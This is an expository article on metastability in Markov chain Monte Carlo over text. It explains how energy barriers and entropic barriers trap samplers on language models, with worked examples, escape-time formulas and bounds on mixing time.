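# Metastability and Energy Barriers in Markov Chains over Text

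## What is a Markov chain over text, and when is it trapped?

A Markov chain over text is a random process that repeatedly edits a piece of text, choosing each edit with probabilities that depend only on the current text. Researchers use such chains to sample from a probability distribution over texts when they can score any particular text but can't directly generate texts in the right proportions. Over a long enough run, a well-built chain visits every text as often as the distribution prescribes, but the run required may be impractically long. If the chain can change only one word at a time, every path between two good sentences may pass through nonsense. A chain that avoids nonsense can then spend any run of practical length on variations of the sentence it started from. Physicists call this behaviour metastability and also study it in models of magnets.

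### Sequences, targets and energy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary V. If the length of the text stays fixed at n tokens, the states of the chain are all the sequences of n tokens. This set, Vⁿ, has |V|ⁿ members. The small models in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives about 5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just twenty tokens. Almost all of these sequences are gibberish, but they are still states of the chain.

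The target distribution π gives each sequence x a probability π(x). The energy of x is the same information on a logarithmic scale:

U(x) = −ln π(x) + constant

Energy is measured in nats. A sequence with 1 nat more energy than another is about 2.7 times less probable, and one with 10 nats more is about 22,000 times less probable. Fluent text has lower energy than gibberish.

The probabilities usually come from a language model, and two kinds matter here. An autoregressive model, such as the GPT models, predicts the probability of each token from the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so the energy is a sum over its tokens. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) start from this energy in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*.

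A masked model, such as BERT, learns to predict a hidden token from the tokens on both sides of it. It gives probabilities for the token at each position given all the others, but its training does not ensure that these probabilities are consistent with any single distribution over whole texts. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, tested five masked models and found that none was consistent in this sense, whereas the autoregressive GPT-2 is consistent by construction. Wang and Cho, in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (2019), generated text from BERT by refilling one position after another and took the model to define a proper joint distribution. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) credits Goyal and colleagues with the observation that this procedure does not sample from that distribution. A chain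 that runs on a masked model's predictions still has a long-run distribution, but no formula for it is known, so the "energy" of a text is less precisely defined under BERT than under GPT-2.

### How the chain takes a step

The standard recipe is the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Metropolis and co-workers published the first version in 1953 for problems in statistical mechanics, and Hastings generalised it in 1970, as *Computing Bayes* (2022) recounts. From the current text x, the algorithm proposes a changed text y with some probability q(y | x). It then compares the two and accepts y with probability

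a = min{ 1, π(y) q(x | y) / [π(x) q(y | x)] }

If the chain rejects y, it stays at x, and x counts again in the sample. When each proposal is as likely as its reverse, the q terms cancel and the rule depends only on energy. The chain always accepts a step that lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged, and it accepts a rise of ΔU nats with probability e^(−ΔU). The acceptance formula ensures that a chain that already has the target distribution moves from x to y as often as from y to x, and therefore keeps that distribution. Levin and Peres, in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, derive the rule for symmetric proposals as the one that achieves this balance with the fewest rejections.

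A five-word example shows the arithmetic. It treats each word as one token, and the energies are invented.

| Sentence | Energy (nats) |
|---|---|
| She lives in San Francisco | 18.0 |
| She lived in San Francisco | 18.4 |
| She lived in San Angeles | 29.4 |
| She lived in Los Francisco | 31.0 |
| She lived in Los Angeles | 18.2 |

Suppose the chain is at "She lives in San Francisco" and proposes a random word at a random position. It first proposes replacing "lives" with "lived". This would raise the energy by 0.4 nats, so the acceptance probability is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. The computer draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.31, and accepts the edit. The chain then proposes replacing "Francisco" with "Angeles", which would raise the energy by 11 nats, so the acceptance probability is e^(−11), or roughly 1 in 60,000. The computer draws 0.52 and rejects the edit, so the chain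 stays at "She lived in San Francisco" for another step.

Single-token resampling has no rejection step. The chain picks a position at random, deletes the token there, and draws a new one from the target's probabilities given all the other tokens. This procedure is called Glauber dynamics in physics and Gibbs sampling in statistics. Suppose that after "She lived in San" the target gives "Francisco" a probability of 0.6, with Diego, Jose and Antonio sharing most of the rest. "Angeles" then has a probability of 0.6 × e^(−11), about 1 in 100,000. Since the chain picks the last position only one time in five, the edit to "San Angeles" happens about once in 500,000 updates. Under the first scheme, which proposes tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 48,262, it would happen about once in 14 billion. Resampling wastes far fewer steps on improbable words, but both rates include the factor e^(−11).

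A masked model computes the probabilities for the deleted position in a single pass. With an autoregressive model, changing one position alters the predictions for every later token, so an exact redraw requires scoring the text once for each word in the vocabulary, which Du and colleagues call impractical. Chains on autoregressive models therefore tend to use Metropolis-Hastings with proposals that take less computation to generate.

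### Why anyone runs such a chain

An autoregressive model can sample from its own distribution by generating text from left to right. A Markov chain is needed when the target is a different distribution. Du and colleagues study controlled generation, where the user wants fluent text that also meets some condition, for instance on its content or grammar. They add a penalty to the model's energy for each way a text misses the condition. Any given text is still easy to score, but turning scores into probabilities requires a normalising constant, the sum of e^(−U) over all |V|ⁿ texts, which is infeasible to compute. Generating from the new target left to right is also infeasible, because choosing the first word correctly would require summing over everything that might follow it.

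Metropolis-Hastings avoids the problem because it uses only the ratio π(y)/π(x), in which the constant cancels. This is the method's main advantage, and *Computing Bayes* notes that Hastings stressed it from the outset. The same cancellation lets researchers sample from the power distribution, a sharpened version of a model's distribution that a later section covers.

The chains above run over a model's outputs, but a chain can also run over its inputs. Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate how often a random prompt makes a particular rare token the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so drawing prompts at random would usually find no such prompt within their budget of 65,536 model calls. They instead ran a Metropolis-Hastings chain over prompts, with a target that multiplies a prompt's ordinary probability by exp(M/T),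 where M is the model's score for the rare token and T is an adjustable temperature. Each step proposes replacing one token at a random position, using the model's gradients to choose the replacement. They then reweighted the prompts the chain visited to estimate the probability for ordinary prompts.

The distinction affects what a barrier consists of. For a chain over outputs, high energy mostly means text to which the model assigns low probability, such as "San Angeles". In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the tokens of a prompt are independent under its ordinary distribution, so grammar does not affect the energy. Any barriers must come from how the model's score depends on combinations of tokens.

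### Convergence in the limit, and how long it takes

A stationary distribution is one that another step of the chain leaves unchanged. In single-token resampling, any text can turn into any other in n updates or fewer, because language models give every token positive probability in every context. Sana and colleagues show that this is enough to guarantee a unique stationary distribution, which the chain approaches from every starting text.

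Total variation distance measures how close the chain's distribution is to the stationary distribution. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. The mixing time is the number of steps after which this distance is at most some small number, by convention 1/4, whatever the starting text. The choice of 1/4 matters little. Levin and Peres show that reaching a distance of 0.01 takes at most seven times as long.

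The general convergence theorem for finite chains states that the distance from the stationary distribution after t steps is at most Cαᵗ, for some constant C and some α below 1, but α can be arbitrarily close to 1. Levin and Peres open their book with a two-state chain, which can serve as a simplified model of a text chain with two groups of coherent texts. Suppose the chain switches from either state to the other with probability one in a million per step. In the long run it spends half its time in each. Each step multiplies the distance by 0.999998, so after 10,000 steps from a known start the distance has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49, and the mixing time is about 347,000 steps. With a switching probability of one in a trillion, the theorem would still hold, but the mixing time would be about 350 billion steps. A proof that a sampler converges to its target is therefore not enough by itself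 to justify trusting the output of a run of any particular length.

### Basins, barriers and trapping

In the five-word example, the chain can swap "lives" for "lived", "She" for "He", or Francisco for Diego or Jose, all with little increase in energy. Texts like these form a basin, a set of sequences among which the chain moves easily and which it rarely leaves. "She lived in Los Angeles" is slightly more probable than its San Francisco counterpart, but it lies in another basin. One-word edits lead there through "San Angeles" at 29.4 nats or through "Los Francisco" at 31.0.

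The energy barrier makes this precise. Every route from one basin to the other has a peak, the highest energy along the way. *Exploring Metastability in Ising models* (2025) calls the lowest of these peaks the communication height, and the barrier is this height minus the energy of the starting text. Here it is 29.4 − 18.4 = 11 nats, provided that no route through other words has a lower peak.

That proviso matters for real text. *Energy Landscape and Metastability of Stochastic Ising and Potts Models* (2021) describes the barrier as a global feature of the landscape, since finding it means checking the maximum energy of every connecting path. Any single path between two texts gives an upper bound on the barrier, but a lower bound requires showing that every path reaches at least that energy, which no search over 10⁹³ sequences can do without help from theory.

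Whether a chain gets stuck depends on the allowed moves as well as the target distribution. A chain that could replace two neighbouring words at once could go from "San Francisco" to "Los Angeles" in one step and meet no barrier, even though the energies of the five sentences would be the same as before.

A chain is metastable when it settles quickly inside a basin and takes far longer to leave. *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains* gives a similar loose description but calls a precise definition "a rather tricky business", partly because one chain can have basins within basins on different time scales. In the magnet models, the chain stays near one low-energy arrangement for a long time before a rare, rapid transition to another. The typical wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, and a later section derives the formula.

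Whether a metastable chain counts as trapped depends on the length of the run. If the run is much shorter than the typical escape time, and the target puts a substantial share of its probability in other basins, the sample will misrepresent the target. If half the probability lies in other basins, a chain that has not left its first basin is at a total variation distance of about one half or more from the target, however thoroughly it has explored that basin. The run may show no sign of this problem, because the chain keeps accepting edits, the sentence keeps changing, and averages over the sample may look steady.

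Real chains do get stuck for long stretches, even on text that is false or nonsensical. Sana and colleagues ran single-token resampling on BERT, and by about step 2,000 one of their chains had reached a sentence about making ornamental guacamole in twentieth-century England, which people served "with boiled cigars". The chain was still at that sentence at step 10,000. Their explanation is that BERT's predictions reflect which words tend to occur together in its training data, so a sentence can be locally stable without being factually consistent.

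## Why does changing a text's meaning, language or stance lead through incoherent text?

The barrier between "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" exists because each word in these names makes the other more likely. Most texts contain many such dependencies, so changing a text's meaning, language or opinion often requires passing through sentences that are less coherent than the original or the final text. But a chain can easily make some large changes of meaning because they break no dependencies.

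### Words that depend on each other

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* gives "Papua New Guinea" as an example. Once a chain on BERT reaches these three words, it is unlikely to change any one of them while the other two stay. Similarly, the idioms "he kicked the bucket" and "he bit the dust" mean the same thing, but one-word edits between them pass through "he bit the bucket" or "he kicked the dust". Both are grammatical, so the barrier is probably lower than the one around a place name.

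Grammatical agreement links words that are further apart. In French, articles, adjectives and participles change with the gender of the noun. To turn "La vieille maison blanche est vendue" (the old white house is sold) into the same sentence about a castle, "Le vieux château blanc est vendu", a writer has to change five of the six words. If a chain uses only the words of these two sentences, every intermediate sentence contains at least one agreement error.

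A longer route avoids the errors. The chain can first replace *blanche* with *rouge* (red), *vendue* with *vide* (empty), *vieille* with *pauvre* (poor) and *La* with *Chaque* (each). These replacements have the same form in both genders, so in "Chaque pauvre maison rouge est vide" the house can become a castle without breaking agreement. Four more edits then restore the original description in the masculine. This route takes nine edits instead of five, and every sentence on it is grammatical. Detours like this count when measuring a barrier, so considering only the direct route can overestimate its height. The energy still rises along the detour because its sentences are rather odd, and the chain has to find the detour by chance.

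### From English to French, one word at a time

A shared language links all the words of a text. "My brother works in the garden" and "Mon frère travaille dans le jardin" have six words each and correspond word for word. Suppose each word is one token, the chain can only substitute words, and both sentences have a log-probability of −24. For mixtures, an invented rule starts from −24 and subtracts 6 for each place where an English word stands next to a French one. It also subtracts 1 for each word in the language with fewer words, or 3 in total if each language has three words.

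The best route starts at one end of the sentence and keeps the French words together:

| Edits | Sentence | Log-probability (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | My brother works in the garden | −24 |
| 1 | My brother works in the jardin | −31 |
| 2 | My brother works in le jardin | −32 |
| 3 | My brother works dans le jardin | −33 |
| 4 | My brother travaille dans le jardin | −32 |
| 5 | My frère travaille dans le jardin | −31 |
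| 6 | Mon frère travaille dans le jardin | −24 |

The highest point is the half-translated sentence in the middle, 9 nats above the start. No other route through these twelve words has a lower peak, because each must pass through a sentence with three words of each language. Such a sentence has at least one switch, so it is at least 6 + 3 = 9 nats above the start. If a chain translates "brother", "works" and "garden" first, its peak is at least 21 nats above the start, because it passes through "My frère travaille in the jardin", which has three switches and a log-probability of −45.

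Real switches don't all raise the energy by the same amount. *Semi-supervised acoustic model training for five-lingual code-switched ASR* (2019) measured the increase at language switches in speech that mixes English and isiZulu, using an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average energy per word, was 3,292 at switches and 358 elsewhere, so a word at a switch had about 2.2 nats more energy on average. The increase would probably be larger in a model that rarely saw mixed sentences in training.

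After a text switches language, more words in the new language become likely. Llama3-8B often answers prompts in English when it should use another language. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, located the first token in the wrong language in each such answer and replaced it with the token that a multilingual version of the model produced for the same prompt. Across fifteen languages, the average share of answers with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, and for French from 59.3% to 84.0%. The model was writing from left to right, so this experiment doesn't measure a barrier for an edit chain. But it supports the assumption that the energy penalty comes mainly from the switch itself, which is why the best route in the example has only one switch.

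Masked models also represent which language a sentence is in. *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (2023) altered the internal representations of two such models, mBERT and XLM-R, to push them towards a particular language. This made words from that language more probable in a sentence written in another, but did not specifically favour translations of the original words. If a chain on such a model crosses into French, the French sentence may therefore have a different meaning.

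Mixed-language text isn't always improbable. *SASFT* (2025) found unwanted switches into Chinese in responses from Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3, most often in Thai and Arabic text. Many bilingual people also mix languages on purpose. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025) collected naturally mixed sentences and made a variant of each by translating one word, or occasionally a short phrase, next to a switch. This moved the switch without adding another. Larger language models more consistently gave the natural sentence the higher probability. The gaps were widest when the translated words were closed-class, such as articles and prepositions. The uniform 6 nats in the example is therefore too simple. For a large model, the lowest route into French would probably switch languages where bilingual speakers do.

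### Routes with no incoherent step

Negation can reverse what a sentence says in a single edit. Changing one word turns "The bridge is now open" into "The bridge is not open". If the chain can insert words, one insertion turns "The council should approve the plan" into "The council should not approve the plan". The new sentence may be somewhat less probable than the old one, but the chain reaches it without passing through a worse sentence.

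A target that rewards a particular stance can create a barrier where the language model has none. In *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) give the example of "Nothing is impossible" under a target that favours positive sentiment, where one-word edits rarely leave the sentence both valid and positive. "Everything is possible" is just as positive, but it is two substitutions away, and the sentence in between, either "Nothing is possible" or "Everything is impossible", is fluent but negative. Most of the barrier therefore comes from the sentiment score.

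A paragraph that argues for one side is harder to reverse, because its sentences support each other. Consider this invented example:

*The city should now close Mill Street to cars. Drivers there injured many people last year. Shops on nearby streets gained customers after similar closures. Most residents support the plan.*

Four substitutions reverse the paragraph's stance: "now" to "not", "many" to "few", "gained" to "lost" and "support" to "oppose". After the first, the paragraph opposes the closure and then gives three reasons in favor of it. Suppose the target adds 2 nats of energy for each pair of sentences that pull in opposite directions. One reversed sentence conflicts with three others, which adds 6 nats. Two reversed sentences create four conflicting pairs, which add 8 nats, and the energy falls after that. The barrier is therefore 8 nats, although each edit would be easy in an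 isolated sentence.

It is less clear that real models penalise such conflicts this much than it is for mixed languages. People often write paragraphs that weigh both sides, and a well-placed "but" or "although" can make a half-reversed argument read well. Smaller models may also tolerate plain contradictions. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* sampled sentences from BERT such as "The newspaper is published weekly and biannually" and "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters", which human raters found unnatural.

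The biologist John Maynard Smith used a word game to show that a series of small changes can be meaningful at every step. In the game, a player turns one word into another by changing a letter at a time, and every word along the way must be a real one:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

Maynard Smith published this ladder in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), and it became well known through *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970). The words stand for proteins and the letters for amino acids. Natural selection usually removes non-functional proteins before a second mutation can repair them, so he argued that evolution can work only if functional proteins form a connected network.

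He also proposed a rough condition for such a network. If N is the number of sequences one change away and f is the fraction of them that work at least as well, then fN must be greater than 1. For a protein of 100 amino acids, he put N at about 1,000, because the genetic code rules out some of the 1,900 possible substitutions. A twenty-token text with a vocabulary of 48,262 has about 965,000 neighbours, so roughly one in a million would have to be acceptable. Ordinary sentences easily meet this condition, since "she" can usually be replaced with "he". But the condition only suggests that large networks exist, and two particular texts may still lie in different ones.

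The connectivity of English words varies with their length. Maynard Smith described eight-letter words as isolated islands in a sea of nonsense. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* (Smerlak, 2021) reports that the largest connected network of four-letter words contains 2,268 of 2,403 words, or 94%, while the largest network of seven-letter words contains only 2,081 of 10,926, or 19%.

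A path can be hard to follow even if every text along it is meaningful. In Smerlak's simulations of evolving populations of 1,000 words, GENE almost always arose from WORD within 10,000 generations, but ARTS rarely arose from OPUS, although a path of real words connects them. That path is narrow, and the populations drifted away from it towards words with more real neighbours. A single Markov chain has no competing variants, but it can also take a long time to find a narrow path, even one with no energy barrier.

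### How the allowed moves change the barrier

The barrier between two texts depends on which moves the chain can make. For example, a chain that can swap neighbouring words gets from "She only eats fish" to "She eats only fish" in one step. A chain that can insert and delete words can go through "She eats fish". If a chain can only substitute words, the direct route goes through "She eats eats fish" or "She only only fish", which are both incoherent. It can stay coherent by taking a longer route that uses "smoked" first as a verb and then as an adjective: "She only smoked fish", "She eats smoked fish", "She eats only fish".

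Replacing whole phrases doesn't always help much. In the translation example, suppose the chain can replace several neighbouring words in one step. Under the same invented rule, the barrier falls as follows:

| Most neighbouring words replaced at once | Barrier (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 or 3 | 8 |
| 4 or 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 |

Unless a single step translates the whole sentence, the chain must pass through a sentence that mixes the two languages, and even the lowest-energy mixed sentence is 7 nats above the starting sentence.

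A larger move also has to propose the right words. If a chain replaces two neighbouring words of "She lived in San Francisco" with random ones, it picks the last two words one time in four and draws "Los Angeles" once in 48,262² attempts, so it proposes the new city about once in nine billion steps. The one-word chain with random proposals made the first half of this change, to "San Angeles", about once in 14 billion steps, so removing the barrier saves little time even compared with that half alone. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) explains more generally that when a distribution is concentrated in a few small regions of a very large space, almost all distant moves land somewhere improbable. It suggests running the chain on a model's learned representation of the data instead. In an image model, a small step that changes one variable of the representation might change which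 object is in the picture, which is a large change in the pixels.

Zhang and colleagues kept their chain on the text itself and used a search to find good multi-word edits. Their target multiplies a BERT score by a penalty for each constraint a sentence violates. In their main example, the chain must get from "Paris is located in France" to a question that contains "Paris" and "located", such as "Which country is Paris located in?". An earlier sampler, CGMH, inserts, deletes or replaces one word per step. If it deletes "is", the sentence becomes ungrammatical and violates another constraint. The acceptance ratio for this step was 5.93 × 10⁻¹², equivalent to an energy rise of about 26 nats.

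Much of that rise may come from the penalty rather than the language model. Zhang and colleagues set the algorithm's penalty factor at around 10⁻¹⁰, and if the target uses a similar value, one extra violation adds about 23 nats. They also state without proof that every path of one-word edits meets such a barrier. This may be true of the question they chose, but other questions that meet the constraints are easier to reach. Replacing "Paris" with "What" gives "What is located in France?", which lacks a keyword but is now a question, so it violates no more constraints than the original. Replacing "France" with "Paris" then gives "What is located in Paris?", which meets them all.

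The method picks several positions at random, three in the experiments. At each one, it can replace the word, insert a new one, delete the word or leave it alone. New words are first specified only by category, such as question word, auxiliary verb or other. With these three categories, each position has eight options (three replacements, three insertions, deletion and no change), so three positions give 8³ = 512 combinations. The method groups these by how many constraints they violate and almost always chooses from the group with the fewest violations. A language model then fills in the words, and the Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts or rejects the result. In the Paris example, one such step moves "is" to the front to give "Is Paris located in France?", and another produces the target question. Both steps have an acceptance probability of 100%.

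Zhang and colleagues ran their method for 100 steps and the one-word sampler for 300, because each step of their method involves three words. Every task also required the text to include given keywords.

| Task | Valid, one-word edits | Valid, tree search | Accepted, one-word edits | Accepted, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 18.33% | 92.67% | 5.45% | 24.50% |
| Commands | 91.32% | 97.75% | 5.49% | 15.66% |
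| Positive sentences | 96.33% | 96.67% | 6.72% | 11.09% |

The difference in validity is by far the largest for questions, which need a question word, an auxiliary verb and the keywords in a workable order, whereas a command mainly needs the right opening. Barriers between sentences that differ by several coordinated edits would produce this pattern. However, the new method also steers its proposals towards sentences that meet the constraints, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of changing several words at once. Zhang and colleagues also kept only the most probable sentence from each run, so the validity figures measure how well each method finds good sentences, not whether either chain visited sentences in proportion to their target probabilities.

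A literature search found no measured barrier between a text and its translation, or between two texts that argue opposite sides. The closest figure it found is the acceptance ratio in the Paris example, which covers a single edit and includes the penalty. Biologists have begun to study the corresponding problem for proteins. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* looks for paths of mutations that connect distantly related proteins while keeping fitness high at every step, and notes that few tools exist for tracing such paths.

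## How long does a chain take to cross a barrier?

The time a chain takes to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) traces this rule to van 't Hoff, who proposed it for the rates of chemical reactions, and to Arrhenius, who gave it a physical justification. For chains over text, the barrier's height often explains only part of the crossing time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a chain can also take a very long time to reach a way out that is not at all improbable.

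### Energy, temperature and time

The communication height H(x, y) is the lowest peak energy among all routes between two texts x and y. The barrier out of x is Γ = H(x, y) − U(x). The communication height is the same in both directions, but the barrier may not be. In the translation example, both sentences have an energy of 24 nats and the barrier is 9 nats each way. If the French sentence had an energy of 27 nats, the barrier from French to English would be 6 nats.

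A temperature τ divides all the energies, which makes the target proportional to e^(−U/τ). At τ = 1 this is the original target. The exponential law states that the mean escape time is roughly

C × e^(Γ/τ)

where C depends on the moves and on the shape of the landscape. In the exponent, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the barrier.

A short argument shows why escape can't be much faster than this. The Metropolis-Hastings rule balances the traffic between any two texts, over many steps as well as over one. Write Pᵗ(x, z) for the probability that a chain started at x is at z after t steps. If z is the text at the peak, balance means that π(x) Pᵗ(x, z) = π(z) Pᵗ(z, x). The last factor is a probability, so it is at most 1, and therefore

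Pᵗ(x, z) ≤ π(z)/π(x) = e^(−Γ/τ)

If every route passes through z, the chance that the chain crosses within t steps is at most t × e^(−Γ/τ). For a barrier of 11 nats at τ = 1, the chance of reaching the peak within 1,000 steps is at most 1.7%. If there are several peaks, the bound is the sum of their contributions.

Escape isn't much slower either. When a route rises steadily to its peak, the acceptance probabilities of its steps multiply to exactly e^(−Γ/τ), so a chain that repeatedly attempts the route will eventually cross. Cirillo, Nardi and Sohier (2018), in *Metastability for general dynamics with rare transitions*, prove both bounds for a large class of chains started in the deepest basin outside the most probable states. For any small ε, the probability that the chain first reaches the most probable states between e^((Γ−ε)/τ) and e^((Γ+ε)/τ) steps approaches 1 as the temperature goes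 to zero.

The class includes single-token resampling. Resampling gives a particular edit a different probability than Metropolis-Hastings does, but the communication heights are the same because the chain can make any edit in two updates, first to the most probable token at that position and then to the new token, without exceeding the higher of the two texts' energies.

### Three texts in a row

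The smallest chain with a barrier has three states in a row, the texts A, V and B. A and B are equally probable, and V has 10 nats more energy than either. At each step the chain proposes a move left or right, with probability 1/2 each, and stays where it is if there is no state on that side. The temperature is 1.

From A, the chain proposes V half the time and accepts with probability e^(−10), so it waits 2e^10 steps on average before it gets there. From V it accepts any proposal, since both neighbours have lower energy. Half the time it goes on to B, and half the time it falls back to A and has to start again. If T is the expected number of steps from A to B, then

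T = 2e^10 + 1 + T/2

which gives T = 4e^10 + 2, or about 88,000 steps. The general formula for passage times along a line of states in Barrera, Bertoncini and Fernández (2009), *Abrupt convergence and escape behavior for birth and death chains*, leads to the same number.

The table repeats the calculation for other barriers. The last column assumes that the computer makes 1,000 steps per second.

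| Barrier (nats) | e^barrier | Expected steps from A to B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 596 | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 | 22,026 | 88,108 | 88 seconds |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 22 days |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 1,350 years |

Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times faster can cross a barrier only 7 nats higher in the same time.

Steinhardt and Liang (2015), in *Learning Fast-Mixing Models for Structured Prediction*, use a three-state chain of this kind to show how a short run fails. The middle state has 3δ times the probability of either mode, and the mixing time is about 1/δ. A run much shorter than 1/δ draws almost all its samples from just one of the two modes. For δ = 10⁻⁴, the value in their plot, the middle state is only about 8 nats above the modes in energy.

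Several barriers in a row delay a chain less than one high barrier. *Effect of energy degeneracy on the transition time* (Bet, Jacquier and Nardi, 2022) studies chains that must pass through an intermediate basin to reach the most probable state, with barriers of the same height before and after it. The mean times for the two stages add, so the second barrier increases the constant C but does not change the exponent.

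### Why waiting brings escape no nearer

In the three-state chain, every step from A has the same tiny chance of starting a successful crossing, no matter how long the chain has been there. The successful crossing takes two steps, A to V and V to B, and the rest of the 88,000 steps are failed attempts.

Larger basins behave in much the same way if the chain moves around inside them quickly. Berglund's sketch of the proof, for a particle that moves at random in a landscape, divides time into windows of equal length. In each window the particle leaves with a small probability p. If it fails, it has time to return to the bottom of its basin, which erases any progress it had made. The number of windows until it succeeds is therefore roughly geometric, with a mean of 1/p, and at low temperature the waiting time approaches an exponential distribution:

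probability of still being in the basin after s times the mean escape time ≈ e^(−s)

This distribution is memoryless. A run of 10,000 steps from A has about an 11% chance of reaching B. If it doesn't, the next 10,000 steps have the same chance, and the expected remaining time is still 88,000 steps. Exponential waiting times also vary widely. Half of all runs cross within about 61,000 steps, but one in twenty takes more than 264,000, so a single observed crossing time is a poor estimate of the mean.

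Barrera and colleagues prove that, for chains on a line, the final climb out of a basin has the same statistics as a fall from the edge to the bottom, played backwards. The chain spends an exponentially long time near the bottom, then climbs out with little warning and almost no interruption. If a text chain behaves like this, an English sentence stays English for nearly the whole run, apart from brief excursions, and then changes to French in a short burst rather than gradually.

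A high barrier is not enough to make the escape time exponentially distributed. Cirillo and colleagues also assume that, from any starting state, the chain reaches a particular reference state or the most probable states in a time that is negligible compared with the escape time. A basin of texts may contain smaller basins that violate this condition. Suppose that some of them take 10,000 steps to leave and others take a million. A chain still in the larger basin after 100,000 steps is probably in one of the deeper smaller basins, so its expected remaining time has increased.

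### A bound that needs no landscape

The mixing time also has a lower bound that doesn't depend on energies, routes or low temperatures. For a set S of texts with at most half of the target probability, the conductance Φ is the probability that a chain leaves S in one step when its starting text is drawn from S in proportion to the target probabilities.

Start such a chain in S. For it to be outside S after t steps, it must have left at one of those steps. At each step, the probability that it crosses from S to the outside is at most Φ, because a chain started from the whole target distribution stays in that distribution and crosses at the same rate every time. So after t steps at least 1 − tΦ of its probability is still in S. The target has at most 1/2 there, and the total variation distance between the two is therefore at least 1/2 − tΦ. This is more than 1/4 as long as t is less than 1/(4Φ),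 which means that

t_mix(1/4) ≥ 1/(4Φ)

In the three-state chain, let S contain only A. The chain leaves S with probability e^(−10)/2 per step, so the mixing time is at least e^10/2, or about 11,000 steps. The exact mixing time is about 30,500 steps. This is shorter than the expected passage time of 88,000 steps because the chain's distribution almost perfectly matches the target once the chain is equally likely to be at A or B, even though it may not have crossed yet.

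The limit of one half on the size of S matters when one basin is more probable than the other. If the energy of B rises by 3 nats and V stays the same, leaving A still takes on the order of e^10 steps, but leaving B takes only on the order of e^7. The mixing time is set by the shorter of these times, because A now has 95% of the probability, so a chain that starts at A and never leaves is already within 0.05 of the target. Bet and colleagues prove the general version at low temperature. For each state outside the most probable ones, they measure the barrier the chain must cross to reach a state of lower energy. The largest of these barriers sets the exponent of the mixing time.

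The bound assumes only that the chain has a stationary distribution, so it applies to chains on masked models such as BERT, whose stationary distribution has no known formula. Using the bound still requires finding a set S and showing that the chain rarely leaves it.

### What the prefactor adds

The exponential law leaves the constant C open. The Eyring-Kramers law fills it in. For a particle in a smooth landscape V with a single coordinate, C is

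2π / √(V″(bottom) × |V″(peak)|)

where V″ is the curvature. Flat bottoms and flat peaks make the wait longer. With more coordinates, the width of the pass also matters. Berglund compares it to a mountain pass, which is easier to get through if it is broad. Eyring and Kramers published the formula in 1935 and 1940, but mathematicians only completed a full proof in 2004.

Texts have no curvature, so chains over text need the version for finite sets of states. Berglund and Dutercq (2013), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for Markovian jump processes with symmetries*, treat each basin as one state, and the mean escape time in their formula is

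(m/c) × e^(Γ/τ)

where m is the weight of the basin and c measures how readily the chain uses the highest link on the best route. In the three-state chain, m is 1. The chain proposes V half the time and goes on to B from half of its visits, so c is 1/4 and the prefactor is 4. If the basin contains 1,000 equally probable texts and only one of them has an edit that leads to the pass, m is 1,000, and the escape takes 1,000 times as long.

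Several routes of equal height make c larger. *Energy Landscape and Metastability of Stochastic Ising and Potts Models* works this out for magnets on a three-dimensional grid, where each site has one of q possible states, called spins, and neighbouring spins tend to agree. At low temperature, the grid moves from one uniform arrangement to another one spin at a time. The paper finds a prefactor of about 1/8 for a large box with three unequal sides, where the change must proceed in one particular direction. In a cube, the change can proceed in six ways, and the prefactor falls to 1/48.

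These small values are for continuous-time dynamics, in which every site can change at its own rate. If the chain instead picks one site and one new spin per step, the mean time is multiplied by the number of possible picks, q times the number of sites. For a grid of 1,000 sites with two spins, this factor is 2,000. In text it is far larger, since q corresponds to the vocabulary size.

### Exits that are hard to find

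Suppose a text has 20 tokens, the vocabulary has 50,000, and exactly one edit leads out of the basin. Suppose also that this edit doesn't raise the energy, so the chain would accept it immediately. A chain that proposes a uniformly random token at a random position proposes this edit on average once in 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 steps. The energy barrier is zero, but the wait is about as long as for a barrier of 13.8 nats, because e^13.8 is about a million.

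Physicists call this kind of obstacle an entropic barrier. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, and here the chain is slow because the way out is one of very many possibilities. Most real barriers combine energy and entropy. In the San Francisco example, the uniform chain made the edit to "San Angeles" about once in 14 billion steps. The energy rise of 11 nats explains a factor of about 60,000. The remaining factor of about 241,000 is the number of possible edits, 5 positions times 48,262 tokens, so the search slows the chain more than the energy rise does.

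Better proposals can remove this part of the delay. If the chain resamples single tokens and the model gives the required token a probability of 0.1, the exit from the 20-token text comes up on average once in 200 updates instead of once in a million. But resampling doesn't help if the chain has to get several other words right before the exit is available.

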